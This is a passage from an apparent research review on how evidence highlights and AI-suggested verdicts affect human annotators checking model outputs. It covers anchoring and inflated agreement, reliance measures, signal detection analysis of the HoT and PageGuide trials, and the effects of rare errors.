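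Each annotator is right 75% of the time with or without the suggestion, but a majority vote of three is right less often with it. When the suggestion is right, each annotator is right with probability 0.85 and the majority with probability 0.939. When it is wrong, these probabilities fall to 0.45 and 0.425. Overall, the majority is right 0.75 × 0.939 + 0.25 × 0.425 = 81.1% of the time, compared with 84.4% without the suggestion.

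Highlights that really improved people's judgement could produce exactly the same kappa:

| | Unassisted | Annotators become more accurate | Annotators follow a shared suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy of one annotator | 75.0% | 80.4% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 84.4% | 90.0% | 81.1% |
| Claims on which all three agree | 43.8% | 52.8% | 52.8% |
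| Claims on which all three agree and are wrong | 1.6% | 0.8% | 4.4% |

The last row is the most worrying for a project that treats unanimous verdicts as settled, because the shared suggestion makes unanimous mistakes almost three times as common, and no disagreement reveals them. Hiring more people doesn't solve the problem. Nine unassisted annotators would reach the right majority verdict 95% of the time, but nine who follow the suggestion would do so only 84% of the time. Adding more than nine of these annotators makes the majority verdict slightly less accurate, because most of them are wrong whenever the suggestion is.

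When annotators share a suggestion that is exactly as accurate as they are, kappa rises from κ₀ to f² + (1 − f²)κ₀, where f is each annotator's probability of following it. Either higher accuracy or shared anchoring could explain the difference between FactCCX's two kappas. If errors were independent, the kappas would correspond to accuracies of about 70% and 75%. But accuracy could also have stayed at 70% if annotators followed a shared suggestion of the same accuracy on about a third of the claims.

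Following a suggestion can also improve accuracy. If the suggestion in the example were right 90% of the time, a majority of three would be right 88.8% of the time, which is better than without it. The example also simplifies by treating a highlight as a verdict. A highlighted sentence that seems to support a claim may act as a verdict for someone who reads nothing else, but this has to be tested.

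### What happens when people review a machine's work

Anchoring is the influence that something a person has already seen has on their judgment, regardless of its merit. Linguists have studied it in part-of-speech tagging, where annotators label each word as a noun, verb and so on. In early work on the Penn Treebank, a large collection of annotated English, annotators agreed 92.8% of the time when they tagged words from scratch and 96.5% of the time when they corrected a program's tags.

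Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, measured both agreement and accuracy. Two annotators tagged 50 sentences unaided. Later they corrected a good program's tags for half of the sentences and a weak program's tags for the other half. Their unaided agreement was 0.947 on a kappa-like scale.

| | Good program (96.4% accurate) | Weak program (81.6% accurate) |
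|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the program's tags | 0.983 | 0.944 |
| First annotator's accuracy, unaided to aided | 98.4% to 98.2% | 98.1% to 95.8% |
| Second annotator's accuracy, unaided to aided | 94.1% to 97.1% | 94.6% to 95.2% |

With the good program, agreement rose partly because the weaker annotator became more accurate. But the first annotator's mistakes also became more systematic, repeating the program's error of tagging past participles as adjectives. With the weak program, agreement barely changed, but the better annotator's accuracy fell by more than two points. Each comparison covers only 25 sentences, which the annotators had already seen once, so the exact sizes of these changes aren't reliable.

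*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports a larger test on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. The five annotators were students with months of experience. For each sentence, one randomly chosen annotator labeled the grammar from scratch and a second reviewed the result. Two others each corrected the output of a different program, Turbo or RBG, without being told where it came from. This produced three sets of gold labels. The researchers scored both programs against each set by the percentage of words given both the right grammatical link and the right label for it.

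| Gold labels from | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| People working from scratch | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| People correcting Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| People correcting RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The programs tie on the labels that people made from scratch, but each scores clearly higher than the other on labels made by correcting its own output. Each program also scores higher on labels corrected from the other's output than on labels made from scratch, because the two share some mistakes that reviewers let through. A developer who used corrected output as gold labels would overestimate both programs and could pick the wrong one.

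The fifth annotator, who hadn't worked on the sentence, then compared the sets without knowing their origin. Where the labels differed, this person preferred those made from scratch in 57% to 64% of cases. Two people had worked on those labels and only one on the corrected output, which could explain some of the preference, but not why each program did best on its own labels. Berzak and colleagues warn that when annotators edit the same machine output, some of their agreement is spurious.

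Language models have the same effect on less clear-cut tasks. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowd workers to assign themes to 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each quote, and some groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4, a model from 2023. A majority chose 40% of GPT-4's themes when they hadn't seen the suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they had. The share chosen by all five people rose from 8% to 38% when the form showed the suggested themes already highlighted.

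GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when it was scored against the majority's labels, although its output was the same. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data went from 4 quotes to 19. Annotators who saw suggestions were also more confident and failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others, so neither measure revealed a problem. The experiment shows that one model's choices can become the consensus of five people who never spoke to each other, but without expert labels it can't show whether the suggested themes were better or worse.

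The effort of correcting errors may add to anchoring. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators reviewed data that an AI system had extracted from emissions tables. When they had to supply a correction for everything they marked as wrong, they corrected less and missed more errors. Annotators who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. If everyone leaves the same default in place to save work, agreement will rise even if nobody finds it persuasive.

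### Evidence from highlights without suggested verdicts

These experiments showed annotators a proposed answer, whereas highlights only mark text, so highlights could influence verdicts less. The two main trials that measured this influence don't show a clear rise in agreement.

In *HighRES* (Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos, 2019), ten crowd workers highlighted the most important words in each of 50 BBC articles. Three others then saw each article with the more frequently highlighted words shaded darker. They rated its summaries from 1 to 100 on whether each contained all the important information and whether it contained anything unimportant. Hardy and colleagues concluded that highlights improved agreement, because the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the ratings divided by their mean) fell in four of six comparisons.

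But highlights also raised the mean ratings, which lowers the coefficient even if people disagree just as much. For one summariser's coverage of important information, the coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.80 while the mean rose from 41.0 to 50.0. Multiplying the two gives a spread of about 34 points without highlights and 40 with them. If the published coefficients and means describe the same pooled ratings, the spread grew in five of the six comparisons. The trial is therefore poor evidence that highlights made people agree. Its task is also unusually open to anchoring, because the shading showed annotators what other people considered important before they judged importance themselves.

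*LongEval* tested highlights on a task much closer to checking a model's output. The researchers took 100 short statements from human-written summaries of science fiction stories and introduced an error, such as a wrong name or a negation, into half of them. Experienced freelancers judged the statements with no highlights, with highlights from a program called SuperPAL, or with highlights the researchers had chosen by hand.

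| Highlights | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa | Median time | Median time, first five statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 s | 115.6 s |
| SuperPAL | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 s | 84.6 s |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 s | 60.4 s |

Agreement was slightly lower with highlights, even good ones, though the differences could be due to chance. Highlights helped mainly at the start of a story, because after a few statements annotators knew the text and no longer needed to search it. Annotators were already 93% accurate without highlights, which left little room for improvement, so the trial can't rule out a benefit on harder claims or for less careful people.

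Five freelancers who had checked model-written summaries with the help of highlights described doing so with some suspicion. Most had searched the source for keywords, especially when a statement looked wrong, and said they needed to read the whole source. One called searching "a safer bet than using the hints". These habits would limit anchoring and may explain why these annotators didn't converge. *LongEval* still advises telling annotators not to rely on highlights alone, because highlights could bias their judgement.

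The same researchers also increased agreement by asking for a verdict on each clause instead of a single rating for the whole summary. On the science fiction stories, the standard deviation between annotators' scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 points out of 100. Some of that drop is arithmetic, because an average of many verdicts varies less than one rating. But smaller questions are also clearer, without hinting at an answer.

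### Tests that separate accuracy from anchoring

The most direct test is to score each arm against gold labels. If kappa rises and accuracy doesn't, annotators are probably sharing more of their errors. Accuracy also gives the kappa to expect from independent annotators, which is (2p − 1)² when the labels are balanced and each annotator is right with probability p. In the example with the shared suggestion, 75% accuracy gives an expected kappa of 0.25, so the observed 0.37 is too high for independent errors. In *LongEval*, the expected kappas are 0.74 without highlights and 0.71 with them. All three observed values are lower, so the annotators show no sign of shared anchoring.

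Anchoring would show up as kappa exceeding the benchmark by more in the assisted arm than in the unassisted one. An excess in the assisted arm alone isn't proof, because some claims are hard for everyone and cause shared mistakes even without highlights.

Researchers can look for this directly by calculating how strongly errors are correlated. If annotators have an error rate of e, the correlation between two annotators' errors is

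r = (share of claims on which both are wrong − e²) ÷ (e × (1 − e))

In the example, two unassisted annotators are both wrong on 6.25% of claims, which is exactly e², so r is 0. With the shared suggestion, they are both wrong on 9.25%, and r is 0.16. If highlights had instead raised everyone's accuracy to 80.4%, r would still be 0. Reading the shared errors also helps, because mistakes that match the highlighted sentence, like Fort and Sagot's adjectives, suggest that people copied them.

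Projects without gold labels can compare annotators across arms. If highlights make people more accurate, assisted annotators should also agree more with unassisted ones. In the example, kappa between the arms would rise to 0.30 if accuracy improved but stay at 0.25 if people were following a suggestion. This test can mislead when highlights reveal something that unaided readers nearly always miss. The assisted annotators would then be right, and would agree with each other but disagree with the unassisted ones. Someone has to check a sample of the disputed claims to see whether this happened.

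Agreement among unaided annotators is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label what texts reveal about their speakers, shows annotators the model's answer only after they have given their own. An expert later reviewed cases where the model and the original labels disagreed, and judged that people had rarely applied a label wrongly but had often missed about half the cases where it belonged. Reviewing only disputed cases exaggerates the omissions, but the model did find labels that people had overlooked. If annotators agree more when they have the model's help, part of the increase could come from catching these omissions.

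The claims with wrong spans are the most informative, but agreement on them can be hard to interpret. In the example, pairs of unassisted annotators agree on 62.5% of claims. When the shared suggestion is wrong, pairs who saw it agree on only 50.5%, because some people follow it and others don't. A researcher who expected anchoring to raise agreement would miss it. But the share of pairs in which both annotators are wrong rises from about 6% to 30%, so the trial should measure shared wrong verdicts as well as each arm's accuracy on incorrect outputs.

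Another option is to adapt the design by Berzak and colleagues. Half of the assisted annotators see highlights from one selector, and half see highlights from another of similar quality, on the same claims. If annotators agree more with those who saw the same highlights than with those who saw the other set, the choice of highlights is influencing their verdicts. This test doesn't require gold labels, but each claim needs enough annotators to compare pairs who saw the same highlights with pairs who saw different ones.

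### Disagreement that comes from the text

Careful annotators won't always agree, because some claims can reasonably be read in more than one way. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had five people check 560 claims from AI-written answers against news articles and say when they were unsure. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 overall, 0.68 for the 56% of claims on which nobody reported doubt, and 0.38 for the rest. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and found that some were mistakes, but others were reasonable differences in how people had read the claim or the evidence.

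Metropolitansky and Larson compare their results with *AmbiFC* (2021), in which annotators checked claims against Wikipedia passages. They report that alpha there was 0.55 when annotators were certain and 0.21 when they were not. Most of the disagreements in *AmbiFC* were about whether the evidence was strong enough. Annotators were divided between "neutral" and either "supported" or "refuted" in 31,144 cases, and between "supported" and "refuted" in only 6,248.

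Highlights could easily change annotators' judgments in borderline cases like these. In the Chinese chemical plant example, unaided annotators may disagree about whether "in 2007" dates the move as well as the protests. Highlighting "2007" in the article would probably lead more of them to accept the claim, but the summary sentence would be just as ambiguous. The summariser's developer would lose a useful sign that the wording is unclear.

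To help tell shared accuracy from shared anchoring, a trial can have a separate group of unassisted annotators mark the claims they are unsure about, and measure agreement on clear and unclear claims separately. If highlights raise agreement mainly on clear claims, they are probably helping people find evidence they would otherwise have missed. A rise confined to unclear claims gives more reason to suspect anchoring, especially if annotators stop reporting doubt. For unclear claims, Metropolitansky and Larson suggest recording how verdicts are distributed as well as a single label, so that a three-to-two split doesn't look the same as a unanimous verdict.

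## Measuring reliance: do annotators follow the highlights

Highlights can lead annotators to accept an incorrect output if they take the colour itself as a sign that the output is right, or if they read only the marked text and miss a sentence elsewhere that refutes the claim. In the factory fire example, one annotator may accept the March reopening because the page shows plenty of highlighted evidence, without weighing any of it. Another may accept it after carefully reading all five of selector A's sentences but not sentence 33, which says that inspectors delayed the reopening until June. Better spans would have helped only the second annotator.

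### Separating the two effects

If annotators take highlights as a sign of correctness, they will accept more outputs, whether correct or not, so their accuracy will rise on correct outputs and fall on incorrect ones. Reporting accuracy separately for each group reveals this pattern but can't identify its cause, because annotators who read only the highlighted text also accept more incorrect outputs.

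To find the cause, researchers can prepare two versions of each incorrect output. One version highlights the contradicting sentence, as selector B did with sentence 33, and the other highlights only sentences around it, as selector A did. Each version goes to a different group of annotators, and a third group sees no highlights. All three groups check the same claim against the same source, so differences in difficulty can't affect the result.

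| How annotators use highlights | Accuracy when the contradicting sentence is highlighted | Accuracy when it is outside the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| As a place to start reading | Rises | Stays about the same |
| As the only text to read | Rises | Falls |
| As a sign that the output is correct | Falls | Falls |

Real annotators will mix these habits, so the size of each change matters as well as its direction.

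Researchers who study medical images have used a similar design. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) showed students 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. A red box marked the cancer in 60 of these and the wrong place in 20, and the other 20 had no box. Another 225 boxes appeared on mammograms without a cancer, so most boxes were wrong, but participants knew that a cancer was likely to be marked if there was one. Kunar reports that in earlier experiments, correct boxes helped people find cancers, but people missed many more cancers when the box was in the wrong place or missing. The cancers were easy to recognise once someone looked at them, whereas a contradicting sentence also has to be understood, so the effect on text could be larger or smaller.

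### Scrolling and eye movements

A scroll log can record which sentences were on screen and for how long. It can show that an annotator never saw a sentence, but not that they read one. The most useful figure is the share of false acceptances in which the contradicting sentence never appeared on screen. If that share is 30% without highlights and 60% with them, highlights probably led annotators to stop reading sooner.

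Total counts of scrolls and clicks are harder to interpret. In the PageGuide study, Nguyen and colleagues found that highlights reduced text selections on multi-step tasks from 2.5 to 0.4 but barely changed the number of clicks. The purpose of the clicks did change, from moving between pages with the back and next buttons to mostly opening evidence links.

Eye tracking can show whether people missed something because they didn't look at it or because they looked but didn't recognise it. *Errors in visual search* uses this distinction to study how visual cues reduce mistakes. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (Drew and Williams, 2017) cites evidence that radiologists never looked directly at about a third of the lung nodules they missed. Better highlights could help with those nodules, but not with ones that a radiologist looked at and dismissed.

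Highlights don't always narrow people's search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected lesions, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and their gaze covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs than without the box. In an earlier mammography study that the paper cites, readers looked at less of the breast when they had AI support, although their accuracy improved. All three radiologists read the X-rays with boxes first, so familiarity with the images may explain why they looked at less of the lungs the second time.

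The gaze analysis left out the lesions that the software had missed, but the accuracy figures include them. Twelve X-rays had a lesion but no box. One radiologist identified 2 of these correctly in the session with boxes and 8 in the session without. The other two did slightly better in the session with boxes (8 against 7, and 7 against 5). Twelve images are too few for firm conclusions, but reporting only averages in a trial could hide one annotator who relies heavily on the marks.

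Comparing people who read beyond the highlights with people who don't can also mislead, because suspicious people read more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Measuring what the highlights changed requires a comparison between randomly assigned arms.

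### Verdicts before and after the highlight

A trial can also collect one verdict before the highlights appear and another afterwards. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that without the first verdict, researchers can't tell whether someone who agrees with a correct suggestion was persuaded by it or already thought so.

Their two measures use only the items on which the first verdict and the advice differ:

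relative AI reliance = (wrong at first, advice right, right at the end) ÷ (wrong at first, advice right)

relative self-reliance = (right at first, advice wrong, right at the end) ÷ (right at first, advice wrong)

AI reliance and self-reliance both range from 0 to 1. A person who always knew when to follow the advice would score 1 on each. Someone who follows all advice scores 1 on AI reliance but 0 on self-reliance.

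Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. After judging each review, participants saw a classifier's verdict and could change their own. The researchers chose the reviews so that the classifier was right on half of them. One group also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the classifier. Relative AI reliance was 29.59% without highlights and 38.87% with them (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 71.87% without highlights and 69.45% with them (p = 0.54).

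The highlights may simply have made people follow the advice more often. The researchers reject this explanation because self-reliance would then have fallen significantly too. But the published test statistic implies a confidence interval from a 10-point fall in self-reliance to a 5-point rise, so the loss could be as large as the gain in AI reliance. The highlights also explained a verdict instead of marking evidence in a source. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows that AI reliance can rise at the expense of self-reliance. Explanations that included examples led to higher AI reliance than explanations based on features of the item, but to lower self-reliance than no explanation.

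Applying these measures to highlights requires a decision about what counts as the advice. The simplest choice is the model's output, which implicitly advises the annotator to accept it. Suppose that an annotator judges 100 outputs, 20 of them incorrect, before and after seeing highlights:

| First verdict | Number of outputs | After seeing highlights | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a correct output | 16 | Accepts 10 of them | AI reliance: 10/16 = 63% |
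| Rejects an incorrect output | 14 | Still rejects 9 | Self-reliance: 9/14 = 64% |
| Accepts an incorrect output | 6 | Rejects 4 of them | Not counted |
| Accepts a correct output | 64 | Still accepts all 64 | Not counted |

The self-reliance score includes the five errors that the annotator caught and then let through. Neither score includes the four errors that the highlights exposed, although exposing errors is the main reason to use highlights. The complete table is therefore more informative than the two scores.

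The measures also treat advice as either right or wrong, but an incorrect output can come with sound evidence. In the B.B. King example, the claim is false and the orange highlight marks the sentence that shows why. An annotator who changes from "correct" to "incorrect" after reading that sentence has relied on the highlight and rejected the output. A trial should record separately whether the output was correct and whether the highlight was sound, and report reliance for all four combinations.

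Asking for a first verdict also changes how people work. An annotator who has already searched the source can use the highlights as a second opinion. Kunar found fewer misses when people searched the mammogram before the boxes appeared than when both appeared together. But people may search less thoroughly when they know highlights are coming, so a separate unassisted arm is still necessary. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which readers covered less of an image when they expected marks to follow.

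### HoT: more acceptance of right and wrong answers

For the HoT trial, Nguyen and colleagues selected 120 answers that five language models had written with highlighting tags. They chose 60 answers to arithmetic problems and 60 to questions about a short passage, with 30 correct and 30 incorrect answers in each group.

The researchers randomly assigned 63 students to see the answers with or without highlights. Each student judged ten answers, with up to two minutes for each and no scratch paper or outside help.

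| | Accuracy on correct answers | Accuracy on incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 78.82% | 72.21% |
| With highlights | 84.48% | 54.83% |

On incorrect answers, students with highlights did little better than chance. Their 17-point loss there is better established than the gain of nearly 6 points on correct answers. If the two groups were about equal in size, the published spread between students gives a confidence interval of about 4 to 30 points for the loss and about −6 to 18 for the gain, so the gain could be zero.

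One scoring rule may have contributed to both differences. When students ran out of time, the researchers recorded their verdict as "incorrect", reasoning that someone who couldn't verify an answer probably had little confidence in it. A time-out was therefore scored as a success if the answer was incorrect and a failure if it was correct. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably timed out more often. If they timed out on 7% of their judgements, and students with highlights never did, that would account for the entire gain on correct answers but only about 3 of the 17 points lost on incorrect ones. Explaining the full loss this way would require time-outs on 38% of the incorrect answers, which seems unlikely given a mean time of 62 seconds.

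The paper's appendix lists four of the incorrect answers that students accepted, and they don't all have the same cause. One question asked how many field goals Garrett Hartley kicked in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage mentions kicks of 46, 19 and 37 yards, but the model answered "two" and left the 37-yard kick unhighlighted, so a student who read only the highlights would have agreed.

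In another case, the model highlighted the right numbers but then multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. A missing highlight can't explain why the student accepted that answer. The student may have taken the highlights as a sign of careful work, or may not have checked the multiplication. In the other two cases, the model skipped a step in a calculation and misread what a question was asking. Four chosen examples can't show which cause is more common. The researchers could find out by sorting all 60 incorrect answers by whether the decisive fact was highlighted, then comparing the loss in accuracy between the two groups.

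### PageGuide: better on both kinds of answer

A 2026 test of PageGuide, by a team with some of the same members, produced a different result. Nguyen and colleagues had 92 students check a web agent's answers in a laboratory, with up to three minutes per task. Each student did eight tasks, half of them with highlights. Some tasks required finding facts on one long page, such as a timetable or a map. Others required checking the steps an agent had taken across several pages. For each task, one group of students saw a correct answer and the other saw an incorrect one.

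| | Accuracy on correct answers | Accuracy on incorrect answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights off | 71% | 60% | 65% |
| Highlights on | 86% | 70% | 77% |

The overall improvement was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the study reports no separate test for incorrect answers. If the 736 judgements are spread evenly and treated as independent, the 10-point gain has a confidence interval from about 0 to 20 points, so the evidence against harm is stronger than the evidence for a benefit.

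Because PageGuide's overall times don't match its breakdowns, the study is better evidence about accuracy than about speed.

The comparison on multi-step tasks also involved more than highlights. According to the study's description of its questionnaire, these tasks showed a screenshot for each step when PageGuide was on and none when it was off. Some students in the unassisted condition complained that they couldn't see the information they were supposed to check. The gain on these tasks, from 76% to 88%, could therefore come partly from access to the evidence rather than from highlighting. On single-page tasks the web page was available in both conditions, so the gain from 53% to 62% is a fairer test of highlighting. The study doesn't report that gain separately for correct and incorrect answers.

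### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones (sensitivity, d′) from how willing they are to accept an output (criterion, c). Researchers developed it for tasks such as picking out a faint signal from noise. Here the "signal" is an error in the output. With H as the share of incorrect outputs that annotators reject and F as the share of correct outputs that they reject, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

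d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means annotators can't tell the two kinds of output apart. With a neutral criterion, a sensitivity of 1 corresponds to 69% accuracy on both kinds, and a sensitivity of 2 corresponds to 84%. A positive criterion means annotators lean towards accepting.

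For HoT without highlights, H is 72.21% and F is 100 − 78.82 = 21.18%. The z values are 0.59 and −0.80, which gives a sensitivity of 1.39 and a criterion of 0.11. The same calculation for each condition gives:

| | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| HoT, without highlights | 1.39 | 0.11 |
| HoT, with highlights | 1.14 | 0.45 |
| PageGuide, highlights off | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| PageGuide, highlights on | 1.60 | 0.28 |

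In HoT, the shift towards acceptance is about twice its standard error, but the fall in sensitivity is smaller than its standard error and could easily be chance. In PageGuide, sensitivity roughly doubled, a change of almost four standard errors. The small shift towards acceptance there could be chance.

These figures are rough because they are calculated from group averages. When people differ in how readily they accept outputs, averaging their rates before calculating sensitivity makes it look lower than it is for a typical person. The standard errors also ignore some of the dependence between judgements by the same person. With the original data, it would be better to estimate both measures for each annotator or use a regression with random effects.

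Reading only the highlighted text can also make annotators accept more outputs, so a shift towards acceptance doesn't prove that they took highlights as a sign of correctness. The shift isn't always harmful, either. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which separates reliance on advice into the same two parts, found cases where people would have done better by accepting more advice, because the AI was much more accurate than they were. It found no clear pattern of explanations helping people tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), overall scores for appropriate reliance improved by 2 to 4 points when explanations accompanied the advice, although people overrode wrong advice no more often (37.7% with explanations and 40.0% without). A better overall score can therefore come from accepting more advice, without any improvement in rejecting wrong advice.

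### Why the two trials disagree

Highlights lowered accuracy on incorrect answers by 17 points in HoT and raised it by 10 points in PageGuide. The difference between those changes is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the trials differed in many other ways, and neither varied any of these features on its own.

One possible explanation is the placement of the marks. HoT coloured matching phrases in the answer and in a copy of the question, so a student could confirm that the colours matched without checking the reasoning. PageGuide linked the answer to a place on the original page, where the surrounding text was visible. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by showing the same outputs with each kind of mark.

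The type of error probably matters too. Half of HoT's questions were arithmetic, and highlighting the right numbers doesn't show whether they were multiplied correctly. PageGuide's tasks were closer to lookups, so the marked evidence would more often show whether the answer was right. Reporting HoT's results separately for arithmetic and reading questions could partly test this explanation.

HoT's shorter time limit may have pushed students towards shortcuts. But PageGuide's three-minute limit wasn't necessarily generous, because its pages were much longer, with a median of about 10,000 words on single-page tasks. Testing the effect of time pressure would require using the same items with different time limits.

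The missing screenshots are the best-documented difference. They made PageGuide's unassisted condition harder, which could account for much of its rise in sensitivity. But they can't explain why HoT's highlights did harm, and PageGuide's single-page tasks improved even without this difference. The most useful next experiment would keep the source visible in every arm, include equal numbers of lookup and reasoning errors, and compare marks in the answer with marks on the source.

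### The break-even point

On HoT's figures, whether highlights raise overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If that share is M, overall accuracy is

M × (accuracy on correct outputs) + (1 − M) × (accuracy on incorrect outputs)

Highlights add 5.66 points on correct outputs and cost 17.38 on incorrect ones. The two balance when M × 5.66 = (1 − M) × 17.38, which gives M = 17.38 ÷ 23.04, or about 75%. Below that, highlights make overall accuracy worse. For every 1,000 outputs:

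| Model is right | Overall accuracy, without to with highlights | Incorrect outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76.2% to 72.6% | 111 to 181 | 127 to 93 |
| 80% | 77.5% to 78.6% | 56 to 90 | 169 to 124 |
| 94% | 78.4% to 82.7% | 17 to 27 | 199 to 146 |
| 99% | 78.8% to 84.2% | 3 to 5 | 210 to 154 |

When 80% of outputs are correct, the annotators' overall accuracy improves by about one point, even though the number of errors they miss rises by more than half. Correct outputs outnumber incorrect ones by four to one, so a small gain in accuracy on the correct outputs outweighs a large loss on the incorrect ones.

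The 75% break-even point is uncertain, mainly because the gain on correct outputs is uncertain. If the true gain were 2 points instead of 5.66, the break-even point would be about 90%. If it were zero, highlights would never raise overall accuracy. PageGuide's figures give no break-even point, because accuracy improved on both correct and incorrect outputs. With 80% of outputs correct, missed errors would fall from 80 to 60 per 1,000 outputs.

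Nguyen and colleagues use the same formula to estimate that HoT would raise people's accuracy by an average of 3.33 points across 17 sets of questions. But their estimate also includes the improvement in the models' own answers when they use HoT. On AQUA, a set of maths problems, one model's accuracy rose from 81.42% to 96.06%, and people's estimated accuracy rose by 5.76 points. If the model's accuracy had stayed at 81.42%, the estimated gain for people would have been only about 1.4 points. On SpartQA, a set of questions about spatial relations that the models often got wrong, Nguyen and colleagues estimate that people would do about 2 points worse with HoT.

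Overall accuracy is also a poor target for a checking project. If the model is right 80% of the time, someone who accepts every output without reading it is also right 80% of the time, which is more accurate than the students were in either arm. On HoT's figures, accepting everything is more accurate than checking with highlights whenever the model is right more than about 78% of the time. A project pays annotators to find errors, so it needs to decide how bad a missed error is compared with a false rejection.

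When 80% of outputs are correct, highlights prevent about 45 false rejections and add about 35 missed errors, so they are worthwhile only if a missed error is less than 1.3 times as harmful as a false rejection. That limit rises to about 5 times at 94% and about 32 times at 99%. By this calculation, highlights are easier to justify with better models, unless the remaining errors are very harmful. But this assumes that annotators miss the same share of errors even as errors become rarer.

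### When errors are rare

Research on visual search suggests that this assumption is too optimistic. Kunar describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when a target appeared on half the trials, 16% when it appeared on a tenth and 30% when it appeared on a hundredth. Trained mammogram readers also missed 30% of the cancers that researchers had inserted into their normal work.

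*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80), but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other items, did not reliably change. The average shift may be too high, because smaller studies found larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

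Several mechanisms could carry over to checking text. One leading account says that people demand more evidence for a rare target and also stop searching sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses to lapses in attention. Highlights could add to early stopping by giving annotators a natural place to stop, and *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) links relevant cues to this behaviour. Most directly relevant, Kunar reports that an incorrect mark does more harm when targets are rare.

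In the laboratory experiment, reducing the share of targets from 50% to 10% lowered the z value of the detection rate by 0.48. If HoT's annotators reacted the same way when only 10% of outputs were incorrect, a rough calculation suggests they would miss about 46% of the errors without highlights and 64% with them, compared with 28% and 45% in the trial. Among 1,000 outputs with 100 errors, they would then accept 64 errors with highlights, rather than the 45 predicted by the break-even calculation.

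Those numbers are a poor forecast for annotators, because finding a shape on a screen is a different task from judging a claim. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, which annotators in a checking project seldom learn. The researchers cite categorisation experiments in which people who got no feedback did the opposite, widening a category as its members became rarer. Annotators might likewise start to reject outputs for trivial faults.

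Neither HoT nor PageGuide can show which way annotators would shift, because half of the answers in each trial were incorrect. A trial could test this by giving some annotators a set of outputs in which 50% are incorrect and others a set in which 10% are, with and without highlights, and comparing the groups on the same incorrect items. If highlights increase the number of missed errors on those items more in the 10% group, trials in which half the outputs are incorrect underestimate the harm highlights do in ordinary use.

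## Deciding what to show beside the highlighted evidence

Software that can find evidence for a claim can usually also explain the evidence and propose a verdict. A project therefore has to decide how much of this to pass on to its annotators. The options form a ladder, on which each step up leads the annotator more strongly towards an answer. In the B.B. King example, the steps would look like this:

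| What the annotator sees | In the B.B. King example | What the annotator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The source alone | The CNN article | Find the evidence, interpret it and judge the claim |
| Evidence | The article with the sentence about Moore highlighted | Interpret the sentence and judge the claim |
| Evidence with reasoning | The highlight and a note that Moore was talking about King | Check the note and judge the claim |
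| A verdict | "Incorrect" | Agree or disagree |
| A verdict with confidence | "Incorrect (90% sure)" | Agree or disagree, knowing how sure the software is |

Tools often combine these, for example by printing a verdict above the reasoning and the evidence.

Irons and colleagues draw on research into how people work with automation to explain why the steps may have different effects. People usually do the whole task better when software automates the search for information, but when it automates the decision, they tend to become complacent, learn less about the case and get worse at catching the software's mistakes. On this account, highlights are fairly safe because they automate only the search, but choosing which sentences to highlight is already part of the decision. In the factory fire example, Selector A gave no verdict, yet its highlights all pointed towards accepting a false claim.

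### Ten versions of one assistant

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most complete test of the ladder. The claims they tested were 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Annotators checked each sentence against the open web, so there was no single source to highlight.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking. It split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. They took the most common verdict and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the assistant's confidence.

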